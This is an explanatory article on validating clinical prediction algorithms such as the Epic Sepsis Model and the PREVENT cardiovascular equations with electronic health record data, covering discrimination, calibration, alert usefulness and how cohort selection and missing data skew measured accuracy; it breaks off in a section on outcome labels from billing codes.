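# Validating Clinical Prediction Algorithms with Electronic Health Records and Other Real-World Data

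## What it means to validate a prediction algorithm on routine health data

A clinical prediction algorithm, or clinical prediction model, uses facts about a patient (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, past diagnoses) to estimate risk. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient already has a condition, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a future event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Clinicians use these estimates to decide whom to test, watch or treat. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. They say that very few reach routine practice, in part because of a lack of fair evaluation in representative patients.

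A hospital that has a risk score from its software supplier can validate it using its electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of each patient's diagnoses, measurements, orders, treatments and notes. The hospital computes scores for past patients and checks them against which patients went on to have the predicted event. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes validation as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data produced it. Validation on these records is harder than it sounds because hospital staff keep them to look after patients, not to test scores.

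### The Epic Sepsis Model and PREVENT

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports in *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices* that one in five American adults with sepsis dies or goes to hospice, and that 93% of 5,430 surveyed hospitals had a standard process for sepsis screening in 2025. Many hospitals screen with software from the company that supplies their EHR. The largest of these companies is Epic Systems, which had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

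The Epic Sepsis Model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 1, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each of the patient's values by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns. Version 2, from 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Epic develops its models on data from a few hospitals, and a customer can refit version 2 on its own past patients before use (local fine-tuning). Hospitals are moving slowly to version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 78 organisations on version 2 and 125 on version 1 (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). By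 August, Epic's figures showed 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2, and more than 100 organisations still on version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

By contrast, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events) estimates the risk of an event that may be years away. An American Heart Association advisory group introduced this set of equations in 2023 to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease in adults aged 30 to 79. Women and men have separate equations, and race is not an input (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*). A doctor can calculate the risk once, at a check-up, from laboratory values and vital signs. Anyone can read the PREVENT equations, whereas Epic gives the full account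 of how it developed version 2 only to its customers.

### Real-world data and real-world evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, defines real-world data and real-world evidence in *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025). Real-world data are routinely collected data on patients' health or the delivery of care, from sources such as hospital records, insurance claims, registries of a disease or product, and wearable devices. Real-world evidence is the clinical evidence about a product's use, benefits or risks that comes from analysing such data. A million stored blood pressure readings become evidence about a risk score only after researchers decide whom to include and what to compare, and a poor decision spoils the result however many readings there are. The FDA's definition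 of an electronic health record (EHR) covers only records that meet national standards for exchange between organisations, whereas most research uses the term for any hospital's digital records.

According to the FDA, traditional clinical studies may be narrow in scope but give researchers more control over error and bias, while routine data can cover a broader range of patients over a longer time. Routine data are also closer to what a prediction model will receive in use. A research nurse measures blood pressure at fixed times by a written protocol, whereas a ward nurse measures it when there is reason to. A model installed in a hospital will run on the ward nurse's readings, so it should be tested on them. However, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, warn that an existing dataset is of little value if it lacks some of the model's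 inputs, if its measurements differ from those in practice, or if nobody recorded when the event happened.

Studies that use routine data can also have different designs. Researchers can randomise patients and then follow them through their ordinary health records, and the FDA lists randomised trials among the designs that such data can support.

### Development, internal validation and external validation

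During development, researchers choose a model's inputs and fit it to patients whose outcomes they know. If they measure its accuracy on those same patients, they usually overestimate it. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They repeatedly drew subsets of between 200 and 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each, using four sensible predictors and ten that had nothing to do with survival. On the full dataset, the model's ranking accuracy was 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the small subsets, accuracy measured on the patients used for fitting ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

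Internal validation estimates how much of the apparent accuracy would remain in new patients of the same kind. Collins and colleagues favour bootstrapping. Researchers draw a sample of the original size from their own patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They repeat the whole model-building procedure on that sample and measure how much better the new model does there than on the original patients. After at least 500 rounds, they subtract the average difference from the apparent accuracy. Many researchers instead split their patients at random into a development half and a test half. Collins and colleagues advise against this because both halves come from the same source, each is smaller than the whole, and a researcher who dislikes the result can split again.

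External validation means measuring a finished model's accuracy, without refitting it, on patients from another place (geographical validation) or another time (temporal validation). Riley and colleagues distinguish between testing a model in patients much like the original ones, which checks whether the result is reproducible, and testing it in a different population or setting, which checks whether the model is transportable. Researchers should expect accuracy to change in the second case, such as when a model developed in general practice is tested in a hospital clinic. For example, when Collins and Altman tested the Framingham risk score for heart disease, which official UK guidance then recommended, they found that it systematically overestimated risk in men and brought no net benefit at the treatment thresholds of the time.

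With large EHR collections that span many sites, developers can combine the two approaches. The developers of ISARIC 4C, a covid-19 model, had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. They fitted the final model to all of these patients, but also rebuilt it nine times, each time leaving out one region and testing the model there. The ranking accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region, which is good evidence that the model did not depend on the practices of any one region.

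Local fine-tuning blurs these categories. A hospital that refits version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model is running a new model whose development data include its own patients, so accuracy figures from elsewhere are for a differently fitted model. Dutta and colleagues, at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, refitted the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024. This is a temporal validation of the Mass General Brigham version, but it gives no direct information about how that version would perform in another hospital system or how version 2 performs without refitting.

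"Validated" is a poor description of a model because patients, treatments and recording habits differ between places and change over time, so no study can settle a model's accuracy for good. The term is also ambiguous, since "validation data" in machine learning can mean the data developers use to tune a model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer the term "evaluation" in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the standard checklist for reporting prediction studies.

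### Retrospective, prospective and silent evaluation

In a retrospective evaluation, the outcomes are already in the record when researchers compute the predictions. Hong and colleagues tested PREVENT this way at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, using records from March 2014 to December 2024 with up to eight years of follow-up. A study that enrolled new patients would have needed eight years to collect the same follow-up. The drawback is that the database as it stands today can include laboratory results that reached the record too late for clinicians to act on.

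In a prospective evaluation, the model makes its predictions during care, before anyone knows the outcome. Hospitals can do this in silent mode, running the model on live patients and storing its output without showing it to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues did so for all 198,494 adult visits during their test period. Silent mode reveals faults that tests on old records miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of the field, lists inputs that fail to arrive, data gaps that shift in real time, delays, and an unworkable volume of alerts. There is no agreed standard for running silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after deployment, cites a 2026 survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues which found that terminology and reporting varied widely between them.

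A prospective study can test a model while clinicians see its alerts. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, version 1 triggered the sepsis alerts until version 2 took over, and then version 1 ran silently in the background. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. The drawback of a live test is that clinicians may act on the alerts, which can alter the outcomes that researchers use to judge the model.

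### From a score to an alert

A score becomes an alert when a hospital picks a threshold and notifies staff about every patient at or above it. Each visit then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the patient has sepsis and whether the visit triggers an alert. Suppose there are 10,000 visits, 3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, 60% of the visits with sepsis trigger an alert (the sensitivity), and 90% of the visits without sepsis do not (the specificity).

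| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| No alert | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| All visits | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which matters to the nurse who answers them. Here it is 180 out of 1,150, or 16%. Staff would evaluate more than six patients for each case of sepsis they find, and would still get no alert for 120 other patients who have it. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who are free of sepsis, is 98.6%, only slightly higher than the 97% of all patients who are free of sepsis.

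PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of visits with the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If prevalence falls to 1% while sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%, 100 of 10,000 patients have sepsis. The model correctly flags 60 of them and falsely flags 990 of the other 9,900. The PPV drops to 6%, and clinicians must evaluate more than 17 alerts for each case found. A PPV from one hospital therefore means little at another unless the prevalence at both is known.

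A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen. The usual summary across all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures discrimination, the model's ability to rank patients. In the example, matching each of the 300 patients with sepsis to each of the 9,700 without it gives 2.91 million pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher score, counting ties as half. When a model predicts events over a period of years, as PREVENT does, the C-index applies the same idea to pairs of patients in which one has the event before the other.

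The AUROC depends on case mix, which is the make-up of the patient group, and especially on how widely the patients' risks are spread. Prevalence in itself does not change it. It is easy to rank a patient in shock above one with a sprained ankle, and much harder to rank two frail patients with pneumonia. Riley and colleagues therefore give no universal pass mark, since 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 might count as high where prediction is difficult.

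The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a patient whose true risk is 30% may then appear to have a risk of 3%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 patients given a 10% risk should have the event. Researchers check calibration by plotting observed against predicted risk over the whole range, because a single summary number can mislead. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, but the model clearly overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above about 20%. This error may not matter much in practice, because doctors would treat all those patients as high-risk anyway, and the predictions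 were good between 5% and 10%, where they are more likely to affect decisions.

The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues point out. PREVENT does give a risk that a doctor and patient may weigh directly, so poor calibration would mislead them.

Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models. Where a threshold matters, they recommend net benefit, which puts true and false alerts on one scale. A team that would act at a 10% risk is in effect willing to evaluate nine patients without sepsis to find one with it, so each false alert cancels a ninth of a true alert. In the example at 3% prevalence, 180 true alerts minus a ninth of 970 false alerts gives a net benefit equivalent to about 72 true alerts per 10,000 visits. At 1% prevalence, the same calculation gives 60 minus 110,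 a loss of 50, so the hospital would do better with no alerts. The calculation gives every true alert the same value, but no accuracy measure can establish whether an alert actually helps a patient.

### Accurate in these data, accurate in the intended patients, useful to them

Calling a model validated can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The narrowest is that the model was accurate in a particular dataset. The measures above are enough to show this if the outcome label is sound. The outcome label is the rule for determining, from recorded data, whether and when a patient had the event.

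A broader claim is that the model would be accurate in the patients for whom a hospital or doctor intends to use it. A large dataset does not ensure this. UK Biobank is a very large research cohort, but it recruited only people aged 40 to 69, and Riley and colleagues note that this leaves a model's accuracy in younger and older adults uncertain. A hospital's own records also leave people out, because they contain only those who came to that hospital, and studies often exclude patients with incomplete records.

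The most important claim for patients is that using the model improves their care. An imperfect sepsis alert may help if it reaches a nurse at the right moment, but even an accurate one achieves nothing if the doctor has already started antibiotics. To test this claim, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians see the model's output with similar patients whose clinicians do not, ideally with random assignment.

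Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications on medical AI and found that prospective and external validation were uncommon. Retrospective results often came without evidence of better care, and only 13 publications (4.7%) measured effects on workflow or process. They chose the publications from more than 43,000 search results using keyword filters that favoured prospective studies, reviews, real deployments and economic evaluations, so such evidence is probably even scarcer in the literature as a whole.

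## How inclusion criteria change who is counted and how accurate a model looks

A hospital may hold records on hundreds of thousands of people, but a validation study may score only a fraction of them. Researchers exclude people who made the wrong kind of visit, left too soon, had too little medical history on record or lacked a blood test. Most of these exclusions are sensible, but each can change a model's measured accuracy even when the model itself doesn't change.

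### From a hospital's population to a validation cohort

Inclusion depends first on whether someone comes for care at all. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes this problem for severe covid-19. Its data included people who entered hospital and people who died, but not everyone ill enough to need a hospital, and frailty or living in a care home may have influenced who went. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026), which simulates selection into health records, lists other likely influences on selection from earlier literature, including income, education, employment, stable housing, insurance and age. How much this matters depends on the model. Someone who never comes to the hospital never gets a sepsis score, so a sepsis validation loses little by leaving them out. Leaving people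 out matters more for PREVENT, because a doctor might use it for any adult in its age range, including one who has not had a check-up for ten years.

Researchers then choose which visits to include. In their silent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, Dutta and colleagues included emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. They excluded visits that began in endoscopy, direct admissions to psychiatry, and emergency visits that went straight to labour and delivery. Emergency visits without admission made up 68.1% of the total, so a study of inpatients alone would have tested the model on less than a third of the visits.

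They also dropped 8,995 of 207,489 visits (4.3%) that lasted less than an hour. Studies of intensive care often set the minimum at 24 hours. *SurvBench* (2025), a tool that prepares intensive care data for research, applies this limit because shorter stays are often transfers or administrative artefacts. But the limit also removes patients who died on the first day and patients who recovered quickly, and a doctor can't know three hours into a stay which patients will stay for 24. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) advise researchers never to define a cohort with data recorded after the prediction, in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. One of their examples is a model for "cardiac patients" that identifies them by diagnosis codes, which staff typically assign after discharge. A 24-hour minimum is fair if the model makes its first prediction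 at 24 hours, because every patient it scores has stayed that long.

Many studies also require patients to have earlier records. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction* (2026) criticises the evaluation of a heart failure model for excluding patients with fewer than two visits. Patients who visit often have more data for a model to use, so testing mainly on them can inflate its accuracy. Patients with sparse or scattered records are also often more vulnerable. Studies of insurance data may instead require continuous cover. The asthma cohort in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) required it for a year before and a year after the starting date, with gaps of at most 30 days, which excludes people who lose their insurance for longer.

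In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such requirements by applying 19 common filters, one at a time, to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 73% of 4 million patients had at least one recorded outpatient visit, 43% had records spanning at least a year, and 18% had records spanning six years. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients there. The filters most often removed patients of unknown race, who made up 36% of the database, so the comparison between racial groups covers only some of the patients removed.

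Requiring complete data favours people who are already ill. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by general health, with class 1 the healthiest and higher classes less healthy. Class 4 patients had five times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

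Including only patients with every predictor recorded can distort a model as well as its cohort. For example, the Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses age, sex, a blood test of kidney function and a urine test for the protein albumin. Delord (2026), in *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, cites a review of more than 3 million patients with chronic kidney disease, in which 81.3% had the blood test monitored but only 47.4% had the urine test. Doctors tend to order the urine test when the blood result worsens or when something else worries them, such as diabetes or symptoms. Among patients who had both tests, those with a good blood result therefore often had something else wrong with them. This makes a good result look less reassuring than it would among all patients and also distorts the relationship between the other predictors and kidney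 failure, a problem called collider bias.

The last filter removes people who leave or die before the model scores them. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who, before their first score, met the criteria for sepsis, went home or died. This is hard to avoid, because there is no prediction to check. Excluding people who die after the prediction is much harder to justify. The asthma study did this to avoid ambiguous outcomes, and it acknowledges that doing so can skew the cohort towards milder disease.

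### Why the same model scores differently in different groups

Suppose a logistic model is perfectly calibrated, so a patient's odds of the event are e^L, where L is the model's weighted sum for that patient (the linear predictor). Suppose also that L is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the event is rare, so odds and risk are nearly equal. The AUROC can then be derived in three steps.

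1. Patients without the event are almost everyone, so their values of L follow almost the same bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s.
2. Among patients with the event, each value of L appears in proportion to how common it is multiplied by its risk, e^L. The height of the bell curve is proportional to e^(−(L−m)²/2s²). Multiplying this by e^L and completing the square gives a constant times e^(−(L−m−s²)²/2s²). This is the same bell curve, moved up by s².
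3. Draw one patient with the event and one without. The difference between their values of L is normal with mean s² and variance 2s². The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The mean m has dropped out, so the AUROC in this calculation depends on the spread of risk, s, and not on the average risk. The AUROC is about 0.86 when s = 1.5, about 0.76 when s = 1.0, and about 0.64 when s = 0.5.

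If the median patient has a 1% risk of the event, the central 95% of patients have risks from about 0.05% to 16% when s = 1.5, and from about 0.14% to 6.7% when s = 1.0. The model's predictions are equally correct in both groups, but patients in the narrower group have more similar risks, so they are harder to rank.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the same formula without assuming that the event is rare. They assumed instead that L is normally distributed, with equal spread, in patients with and without the event. They tested the formula on 9,298 patients in Ontario hospitalized with a heart attack. For a model with several dozen predictors of death within 30 days, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the true value was 0.853. For a model using age alone, it gave 0.790 against a true value of 0.759, probably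 because age is further from a normal distribution. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) finds a nearly linear relationship between AUROC and the spread of risk for several other distributions, and proposes reading the AUROC as a measure of spread when comparing risk models.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that the effect of a change in patient mix on calibration and AUROC depends on whether a model predicts effects from causes or infers causes from effects. A prognostic model may predict a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A diabetes clinic sees a different mix of patients from a general practice, but if people with the same age and cholesterol have the same risk in both places, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. A diagnostic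 model may infer a present heart attack from chest pain and a heart tracing. If heart attacks are more common among one hospital's patients but produce the same signs everywhere, the AUROC stays the same and the model becomes miscalibrated.

To test this, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUROC between the original study and the validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data had no calibration figures, so the reanalysis could not test the theory's prediction about calibration. The Epic Sepsis Model uses both inputs that raise the risk of sepsis, such as age and past diagnoses, and inputs that may result from it, such as abnormal vital signs, so both its AUROC and its calibration can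 be expected to change.

### Accuracy by visit type at Mass General Brigham

Dutta and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The same fitted model produced every score. The table counts each visit once, by its highest score before sepsis began or the patient left. It uses the sepsis definition that the hospitals had trained the model on. The choice of definition also matters, as the next section explains.

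| Visit type | Visits | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted after planned surgery | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| All visits, including 1,397 obstetric | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

The same pattern appeared across triage levels. The AUROC was 0.95 for patients whom emergency nurses had classed as less urgent, 0.88 for urgent, 0.86 for emergent and 0.74 for those needing immediate care. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to "risk compression", because many patients on wards, and especially in intensive care, already have abnormal readings and a raised risk. If the formula above held exactly, a fall in AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 would mean s had fallen from about 1.7 to about 0.95. This is a rough estimate because the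 Epic score is not a calibrated risk. The model may also fit admitted patients less well.

The overall AUROC of 0.89 includes comparisons between patients in different rows, so it is not an average of the rows. About 74% of the patients with sepsis had been admitted through the emergency department, and about 70% of the patients without sepsis had gone home from it. So 52% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC consist of a patient with sepsis who was admitted from the emergency department and a patient without sepsis who went home from it. Doctors rarely need software to tell those patients apart. Only 15% of the pairs compare two patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the comparison that matters to a ward team.

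A higher AUROC does not necessarily make alerts more useful. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, staff would evaluate 8.7 visits to find one case of sepsis across all visits, but only 5.1 among patients admitted from the emergency department, even though the AUROC was much lower for that group. This is because sepsis was more common among admitted patients. The two figures don't describe equally sensitive alerts, since the threshold for admitted patients was higher (18 rather than 9) and caught 69% of cases rather than 82%.

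Both 0.89 and 0.75 are valid. A hospital should use the result for all visits if it wants to screen everyone from arrival, and the result for admitted patients if it wants to alert ward nurses.

### Complete records: PREVENT at Duke

PREVENT needs cholesterol and kidney function values, which many patients lack. Hong and colleagues therefore tested it on two cohorts of adults without cardiovascular disease: a strict cohort with complete records, and a relaxed cohort that also included patients with missing laboratory values or vital signs. They filled each missing value with the median for patients of the same race and sex. The relaxed cohort was meant to resemble real clinical practice more closely, according to Duke AI Health's *Debiasing Clinical Care Algorithms*.

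| | Relaxed cohort | Strict cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 406,230 | 127,151 |
| Women / men | 239,764 / 166,466 | 71,086 / 56,065 |
| Mean age of women (standard deviation) | 49 (20) | 54 (13) |
| Mean age of men (standard deviation) | 49 (20) | 53 (12) |
| Asian / Black / White patients | 4.0% / 26.4% / 63.1% | 6.5% / 22.8% / 65.7% |
| C-index, women | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| C-index, men | 0.75 | 0.77 |

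The complete-records rule removed the 279,079 patients with incomplete records, 69% of the total. Subtracting one column from the other shows that they had a mean age of about 47 and that 28% of them were Black.

The C-index for events within five years barely changed, and Hong and colleagues conclude that PREVENT ranks patients reliably even when data are missing. This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the strict cohort makes up almost a third of the relaxed one, so the comparison is partly between the same people. A C-index for the incomplete records alone would have been more informative. Second, two effects may have cancelled out, because a wider spread of ages should make ranking easier, while giving everyone with missing cholesterol the same few values should make it harder. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026), a news report on the study,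 gives the age limits as 30 to 79. Ages spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 14 years, so the relaxed cohort's standard deviation of 20 suggests that it may include some people outside those limits.

PREVENT modestly underestimated risk at Duke, and by more in the relaxed cohort. Fitting new models to Duke's patients, or recalibrating the PREVENT scores, improved calibration only modestly and hardly changed the C-index. The true underestimate may be larger, because Duke's records can miss heart attacks and strokes treated at other hospitals.

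Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026), in *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, take a less favourable view of the same study. They note that 52% of cholesterol and other lipid values were missing, and that calibration was worst for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and for those from the most deprived areas. They argue that filling in the missing values does not solve the problem, because whether a patient has been tested is related to risk. A 2026 US guideline recommends considering certain drugs for some adults with type 2 diabetes when their PREVENT risk reaches 7.5%, so an underestimate can keep a patient below the threshold, and a patient with no score cannot be assessed against it. Harris and colleagues want a second model that needs no laboratory values. They have developed such a model for people who use stimulants, which gives them an interest in this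 remedy, but the missing data are documented.

Other studies of PREVENT have lost many patients in the same way. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* excluded 339,715 patients with incomplete data, almost half of those eligible, even after restricting the study to primary care patients to reduce the gaps. Such exclusions do not always change the cohort much. In *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification*, the 1,224 patients with complete PREVENT data and the 237 without had median ages of 46 and 47 and the same median systolic blood pressure, although diabetes and high cholesterol were more common in those with complete data. Researchers can't assume the direction or size of the effect of excluding patients, so they have to compare those with and without complete data.

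### Sepsis before the first usable score

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives unstable scores in the first hour of a visit if a complete blood count is not yet available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded these scores. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score before sepsis began, and the study excluded them. This exclusion affects how to read all of the study's main results, which cover 227,091 visits across four health systems and appear in a later section.

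| Health system | Sepsis cases excluded | Visits with sepsis, before and after exclusion | Share of all sepsis cases flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 5.9%, 4.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 7.1%, 6.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 3.7%, 3.5% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 2.2%, 1.8% | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. At Michigan they counted 69.9% of cases, so the model gave an early alert for about 42% of all sepsis cases (60% of 69.9%). A hospital manager who took "60% sensitivity" to cover all sepsis patients would overestimate the share with early alerts by nearly half.

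The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model predicts sepsis when it has the data it needs. Many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, and staff may not have needed an alert for them. But the number excluded depends on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, so the exclusion removes a different kind of patient at each site. Wong and colleagues name the exclusion as one possible reason why accuracy differed between sites. It also affects the comparison with version 1. The first-hour limit does not apply to version 1, but the study dropped the same patients from version 1's results for consistency, including any whom version 1 had flagged in time.

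### Enrolment criteria in controlled studies

A controlled study's protocol specifies who may enrol before any data are collected, and typical criteria exclude people with other serious diseases or unusual treatments. Researchers using routine data sometimes copy these criteria. The asthma study above excluded patients with other significant lung diseases and patients taking biologic drugs for severe asthma. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, a 2026 review, found two studies that had left out "more complex" or "higher risk" patients, whose stays are probably harder to predict.

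The share of routine patients that a trial's criteria would exclude varies with the disease and the protocol, so the best way to measure it is to apply the criteria to a hospital's own records and count. Even mild criteria can together exclude many patients. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tested a blood pressure model on intensive care patients aged 18 to 89 who had stayed more than 24 hours and had at least two valid blood pressure readings. Of the 5,000 patients extracted, 1,060 with complete data (21%) remained.

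Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used one trial of patients with head injuries to build a model that predicts death within six months from age, pupil reactions and a score for movement. In the trial, s was 0.80 and the C-statistic (AUROC) was 0.71, which is also the value the formula Φ(s/√2) gives. They then tested the model on 14 other sets of head-injury patients. In 12 of them s was larger than in the trial, by up to 56%, so the trial's patients were more alike than those in most of the other sets. The C-statistic ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 across the 14 sets.

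To find out how much of each change came from case mix, they calculated what the C-statistic would be if the model were exactly right. They simulated an outcome for each new patient using the predicted risk as the probability, repeated this many times, and measured how well the predictions ranked the simulated outcomes. In one dataset, the C-statistic fell from 0.71 to 0.68 and the calculation gave 0.69, so the model worked about as well as it could in a group of similar patients. In another, it fell from 0.71 to 0.69 but the calculation gave 0.74, so the model's weights were wrong for those patients. The drops were similar, but only the second hospital has reason to refit the model. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) extends the idea to the whole curve of sensitivity against specificity.

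### Remedies, and what reweighting cannot repair

The best remedy is for researchers to write down, before extracting any data, who will receive a prediction, at what moment and for what decision, and then include every such patient in the records. They should drop any criterion that staff could not apply at that moment. For a sepsis alert, the cohort would be every adult for whom the software produces a score, including those who go home two hours later. For PREVENT, it would include patients with no cholesterol result, and the study would have to specify what the doctor does when the result is missing. Some records still need to be removed, because hospital databases contain test patients, duplicate admissions and "ghost" admissions left over from a change of software. Albu and colleagues recommend removing these during data extraction.

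A flow diagram should then give the number of patients at each step, from everyone eligible to the final cohort, with the reason for each loss. It is more useful when it also gives the number of events lost. In the four-system study, the first-hour exclusion removed only a small percentage of visits but up to 30% of sepsis cases. Acitores Cortina and colleagues recommend publishing the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering. *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers* also recommends comparing included and excluded patients and reporting results at several minimum numbers of visits, to show how far the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

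Studies should report accuracy for each group in which staff will use the model differently, such as each visit type. Harris and colleagues would also report calibration separately for patients who lack at least one laboratory value. They cite a study in which PREVENT underestimated risk by 46% in Black adults aged 30 to 39, which an overall figure would have hidden. Results for groups with few cases need careful interpretation. The 1,397 obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham included only one case of sepsis, so the AUROC of 0.80 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.81) describes only where that one patient ranked.

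If a cohort has lost more of some groups than others, researchers can reweight it. Each included patient counts as 1/p patients, where p is the probability that someone like them was included. Suppose a model is intended for 10,000 adults, of whom 8,000 have private insurance and 2,000 have Medicaid. Half of the privately insured adults and a fifth of those with Medicaid have complete records, which leaves 4,000 and 400 people. If 5% of the 4,000 and 10% of the 400 have a heart attack, the rate in the cohort is 240 out of 4,400, or 5.5%. With weights of 2 and 5, the weighted rate is 600 out of 10,000, or 6.0%. The same weights can correct the calibration and the PPV, and they can correct the AUROC if they are applied to pairs of patients.

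This works only if included and excluded patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk. If the 1,600 Medicaid patients without complete records have a 15% risk, perhaps because people who skip blood tests also skip their medicines, the true rate among the 10,000 is 6.8%, and weighting by insurance cannot recover it. Weighting also cannot represent a group that is entirely absent, as uninsured patients would be if none had a complete record. If only a handful did, the result would depend on what happened to those few. The Michigan patients who developed sepsis in the first hour are an absent group. Giving more weight to the remaining sepsis patients would replace them with people who became ill more slowly and had a score.

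## Errors and gaps in the record: outcomes and measurements

After deciding which patients to include, researchers have to establish which of them had the event, and when. A death in hospital is easy to find in the record, but sepsis is harder to identify because no single test confirms it and doctors infer it from an infection together with failing organs. The model's inputs also come from the record, and many are missing because nobody ordered the test.

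### Billing codes, computable definitions and chart review

The easiest outcome label to obtain is a diagnosis code, which hospitals record mainly for billing. Albu and colleagues warn that these codes do not include the time of diagnosis. The codes may also omit a condition, exaggerate it, or list one that doctors considered and then ruled out. Without a time, codes are a poor label for a sepsis alert, which is useful only if it comes before the sepsis. Some researchers look for a sepsis code (explicit coding). Others also accept an infection code together with an organ failure code (implicit coding), but both codes can appear on one discharge form even if the two problems did not occur together.

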